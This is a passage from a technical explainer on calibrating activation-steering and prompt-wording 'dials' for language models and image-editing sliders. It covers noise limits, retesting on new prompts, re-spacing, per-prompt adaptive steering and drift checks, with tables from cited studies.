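| 3 levels | 99.6% | 91% | 75% |
| 5 levels | 91% | 75% | 63% |
| 7 levels | 81% | 67% | 59% |

If the tester wants the higher level to win at least 75% of the time, a spread of 1 point allows about five levels and a spread of 2 points allows three. Re-spacing can't make room for more levels, which would require a wider usable range or more consistent texts.

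The standard deviation of the disgust ratings (2.76 at a coefficient of 0.20) overestimates s when a user compares two answers to the same request, because it also includes differences between raters and prompts. To estimate s, the tester needs several texts per prompt at each setting.

### Testing the new settings

The retest has to use the exact coefficients that users will get. For example, the published slope for Zhang and colleagues' slider describes a wider range of coefficients than the final tool has.

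Testing on new prompts matters because the calibration fits the quirks of the prompts used to fit it. Jin and colleagues measured 13 strengths on ten questions per trait, then requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on ten different questions. Across seven traits, they made 28 requests per model. Before the test, they marked any request outside the fitted range as unreachable.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
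|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable requests, out of 28 | 22 | 20 | 14 |
| Reachable and coherent on the new questions | 19 | 20 | 13 |
| Average error on reachable requests (points) | 6.1 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

The targets are 20 points apart, so the average error is between a quarter and a third of a step, which is small enough to keep most levels in order. Gemma has the smallest error, which on its own would make its dial look like the best of the three, but it could not reach half of the requested targets. For optimism, only one of the four levels was reachable on any model, partly because the dial could only add the trait and the models were already optimistic.

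The procedure also works on an ordinary steering vector. In a follow-up on Qwen with three traits, a calibrated vector could reach 9 of 12 requests with an average error of 8.2 points, while the learned controller could reach 11 with an average error of 6.2. These averages cover different sets of requests, so they don't show which method is more accurate.

If the second judge is stricter or more lenient than the first, the order of the settings won't change, but the difference will look like a calibration error. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to convert each strict judge model's scores to an expert panel's scale. The judges then agreed much better, but the correction raised their scores toward the maximum of 5 and squeezed them into a narrower range. On a dial, such a correction could make the upper steps look too small, so the tester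 should also report the uncorrected scores.

A perfectly even dial won't get a perfect score in the retest. With 190 independent ratings per setting and the standard deviation of 2.76, noise alone would give the five disgust levels an unevenness of about 0.3, so a result near 0.3 would be a success. If the dial fails and the tester adjusts it again, the next test needs another set of new prompts.

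### Choosing among prompt wordings

A dial that works through the prompt has no coefficient to interpolate, but the tester can still calibrate it by choosing the right words. Zhou and colleagues did this for ten levels of five attributes. They collected 20 candidates, such as "slightly relaxed" and "extremely enraged", generated answers with each, and chose the sequence with the lowest value of

(error + spread) / (rating range × relevance)

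The error measures how far the average ratings are from ten evenly spaced targets, and the spread is the standard deviation of the ratings at each level. Dividing by relevance penalizes wordings that make the model ignore the question. A computer can try all 184,756 ways to choose ten items from 20. With so many options, some will look good by chance, so the final test should use questions that were not used in the selection.

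The table shows GPT-4's errors with three sets of descriptions. The fixed set used the same ten phrases for every attribute, from "extremely not" to "extremely". For the second set, the researchers chose the descriptions using every model except GPT-4.

| | Fixed | Chosen for other models | Chosen for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Happiness | 1.76 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| Formality | 1.75 | 1.29 | 0.73 |
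| Understandability | 2.01 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Conciseness | 7.17 | 1.63 | 0.79 |

Selection cut the error by about half for anger and by more for the other attributes. The paper defines the error as an average over the levels in its text but as a sum in its formula. Every reported error covers ten levels, so the percentage reductions are the same either way, but the average error per level is ten times smaller if the reported errors are sums.

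Selecting the phrases moved the average ratings closer to their targets, but answers at the same level still varied about as much. For happiness, the spread of GPT-4's ratings was 1.31 with the fixed phrases and 1.33 with the selected ones. For formality, it was 1.03 with the fixed phrases and 1.07 with the selected ones.

In 26 of 30 combinations of model and attribute, descriptions chosen for other models gave larger errors than those chosen for the model itself. The best description for level 3 of formality was "Highly Inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "Neural", presumably a typo for "Neutral", for Llama-2-70B. Sometimes the best descriptions for two models weren't in the same order. A word's ordinary meaning is therefore a poor guide to the level it will produce.

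### Re-spacing image sliders

Serrano-Lozano and colleagues re-space their image slider for each edit. The system starts with the original image, the full edit and an image at half strength. It finds the two neighboring images with the largest gap in perceptual distance from the original, fits a monotone curve to the distances measured so far, and generates a new image at the strength where the curve predicts the middle of that gap. It repeats this until it has 11 images, leaving out any that look almost the same as another. This takes only 2% longer than generating 11 evenly spaced images. In one example, the result was close to that of a denser method that needed 60 images.

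The researchers also tried this on two other sliders. They used DreamSim, but not TPIPS, for the re-spacing. Reversals are the share of steps where a model's estimate of the edit's success drops noticeably.

| | Unevenness by DreamSim | Unevenness by TPIPS | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeloEdit, before | 1.00 | 0.43 | 7.2% |
| VeloEdit, after | 0.91 | 0.41 | 7.3% |
| SliderEdit, before | 1.20 | 0.43 | 4.7% |
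| SliderEdit, after | 0.87 | 0.43 | 6.3% |
| UniSlider, before | 0.87 | 0.41 | 5.3% |
| UniSlider, after | 0.65 | 0.37 | 4.6% |

SliderEdit's reversals increased by 34% after re-spacing. Re-spacing puts more images where the picture changes fastest, which on this slider is where the edit partly undoes itself, so some images now fall in the middle of reversals that the old spacing skipped. UniSlider had fewer reversals to expose because its training penalizes them.

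The table also shows why the final test needs a different scorer. Re-spacing made SliderEdit 27% more even when measured with DreamSim, but only 1% more even with TPIPS. For UniSlider, the figures were 25% and 9%. Most of the apparent gain came from scoring the sliders with DreamSim, which had also been used to place the images.

For text, the simplest protection against reversals is to avoid placing a setting where the rating falls as the coefficient rises. With the coefficient capped at 0.30, five evenly spaced levels of anger correspond to coefficients of 0, 0.080, 0.181, 0.233 and 0.30. None of these is between 0.10 and 0.15, where the rating dipped.

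In *Measured Sliders*, Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) calibrate sliders for image properties such as brightness and contrast. They apply a series of increasing coefficients to a fixed set of prompts and measure the average change at each one. To remove reversals, they replace each average with the highest one so far. The slider's maximum is the first coefficient at which this curve reaches a target of 60% of the property's normal range across ordinary images. If the curve never reaches the target, they use the last coefficient tested rather than extrapolate.

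With one common coefficient, the effects of the five sliders differed by a factor of 63.2. After calibration on four image descriptions, they differed by a factor of 2.2 on six new ones. This calibration sets only each slider's maximum coefficient. Positions in between are fixed fractions of that maximum, so any unevenness there remains. The negative side uses the same maximum with the sign reversed, even though steering is often stronger in one direction than the other.

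Taking the highest value so far is riskier for text than for images. A program can calculate brightness exactly, but human ratings are noisy, and one average that is high by chance would raise the rest of the curve. For an anger target of 1.9, this method gives a coefficient of 0.096, because the rating happened to reach 1.97 at a coefficient of 0.10. Isotonic regression averages that high rating with the low one after it and gives a coefficient of 0.159.

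### Why one table can't fit every prompt

A calibration table lists one coefficient per level, but prompts start with different amounts of the behavior. On the S-curve in the second section, where the behavior starts at 2%, reaching 53% requires α = 4. On a prompt where it starts at 20%, the same coefficient raises it to 93%.

In this example, the second prompt has the same S-curve, shifted by 2.5 units of α. The tester could generate a few unsteered answers to estimate the starting level, then subtract 2.5 from the table's coefficient, which would bring the result back to 53%. But Pinto found that a new context changed the curve's shape in three of five cases, and no shift can correct for a prompt on which steering has the opposite effect.

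Several methods set the strength automatically for each input. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes one that only decides whether to steer, one that uses a small network to predict the strength, and one that pushes harder the further an activation is from the examples with the trait. The method in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) tests a strong push before each token and steers only weakly if that push would barely change the next-token probabilities.

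Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, multiply the strength by

1 / (1 + e^(2κc))

where c is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the trait's direction, and κ sets how sharply the strength changes. With κ = 1, an activation that already leans toward the trait (c = 0.5) gets 27% of the full strength, and one that leans away (c = −0.5) gets 73%. A second factor reduces or turns off steering on prompts unlike the examples used to build the method.

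That second factor largely preserved the models' performance on unrelated tasks, but it would give a dial a dead zone across its whole range for unusual prompts. Dalili and colleagues tested helpfulness, truthfulness and detoxification, where more is usually better, and stopping once a text has enough of a trait is a different problem from producing 40% of it.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested a simple version on summaries by Gemma 3 4B. Before each token, they checked the activation and didn't steer if it was already further along the trait's direction than the average example with the trait. This reduced the damage to the text but weakened control. On a scale from −1 to 1, the effect on sentiment shrank by 0.12 for news articles and 0.09 for scientific papers, but did not change for chat dialogues.

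The comparison used the same coefficient for both methods, so skipping tokens also meant less steering overall. A lower constant coefficient might have given a similar trade-off. A fair test would compare the damage from each method at equal levels of the trait.

An adaptive method still needs calibration, but of the outer setting instead of the coefficient. It should reduce the spread between prompts at each setting, so the retest should measure that spread. No established rule exists yet for adapting a dial to each prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave this to future work, and Chen and colleagues do the same for adapting their calibration to each image. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) notes little systematic guidance even on choosing one coefficient per behavior. Until a rule for adapting to each prompt is established, separate tables for a few broad kinds of request, such as personal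 messages and technical questions, are a reasonable compromise.

### When to recalibrate

The tester should measure the curve again after any change to the model, the steering vector, the steered layer, the system prompt or the decoding temperature. This is necessary even if the coefficient is expressed as a share of the activation norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* says that such a coefficient "carries the same meaning at every layer and in every model", but this is true only of the relative size of the push, and pushes of the same relative size can have different effects on behavior.

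Recalibration doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Jin and colleagues trained their Qwen controller further and then fitted a new curve. The average error on the three main traits was 6.2 points, but when they requested a hallucination score of 80, the result was off by 15.5 points, most of the distance to the next level. They did not test the old curve on the retrained controller, so we don't know how much recalibrating helped.

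The dial also needs to be recalibrated when the judge model changes or when users start asking for different things. A target of 60 means 60 on a particular judge's scale, and a dial calibrated on emails may be wrong for stories even if nothing inside the system has changed.

A small check can detect drift between full calibrations. The tester keeps 50 prompts and their original scores at a low, a middle and a high setting, then regularly generates and scores new answers to the same prompts at those settings. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and a prompt's old and new scores have a correlation of 0.5, the average change at each setting has a standard error of 2.8 points. On a dial with levels 20 points apart, a drift of half a level would be 3.5 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.
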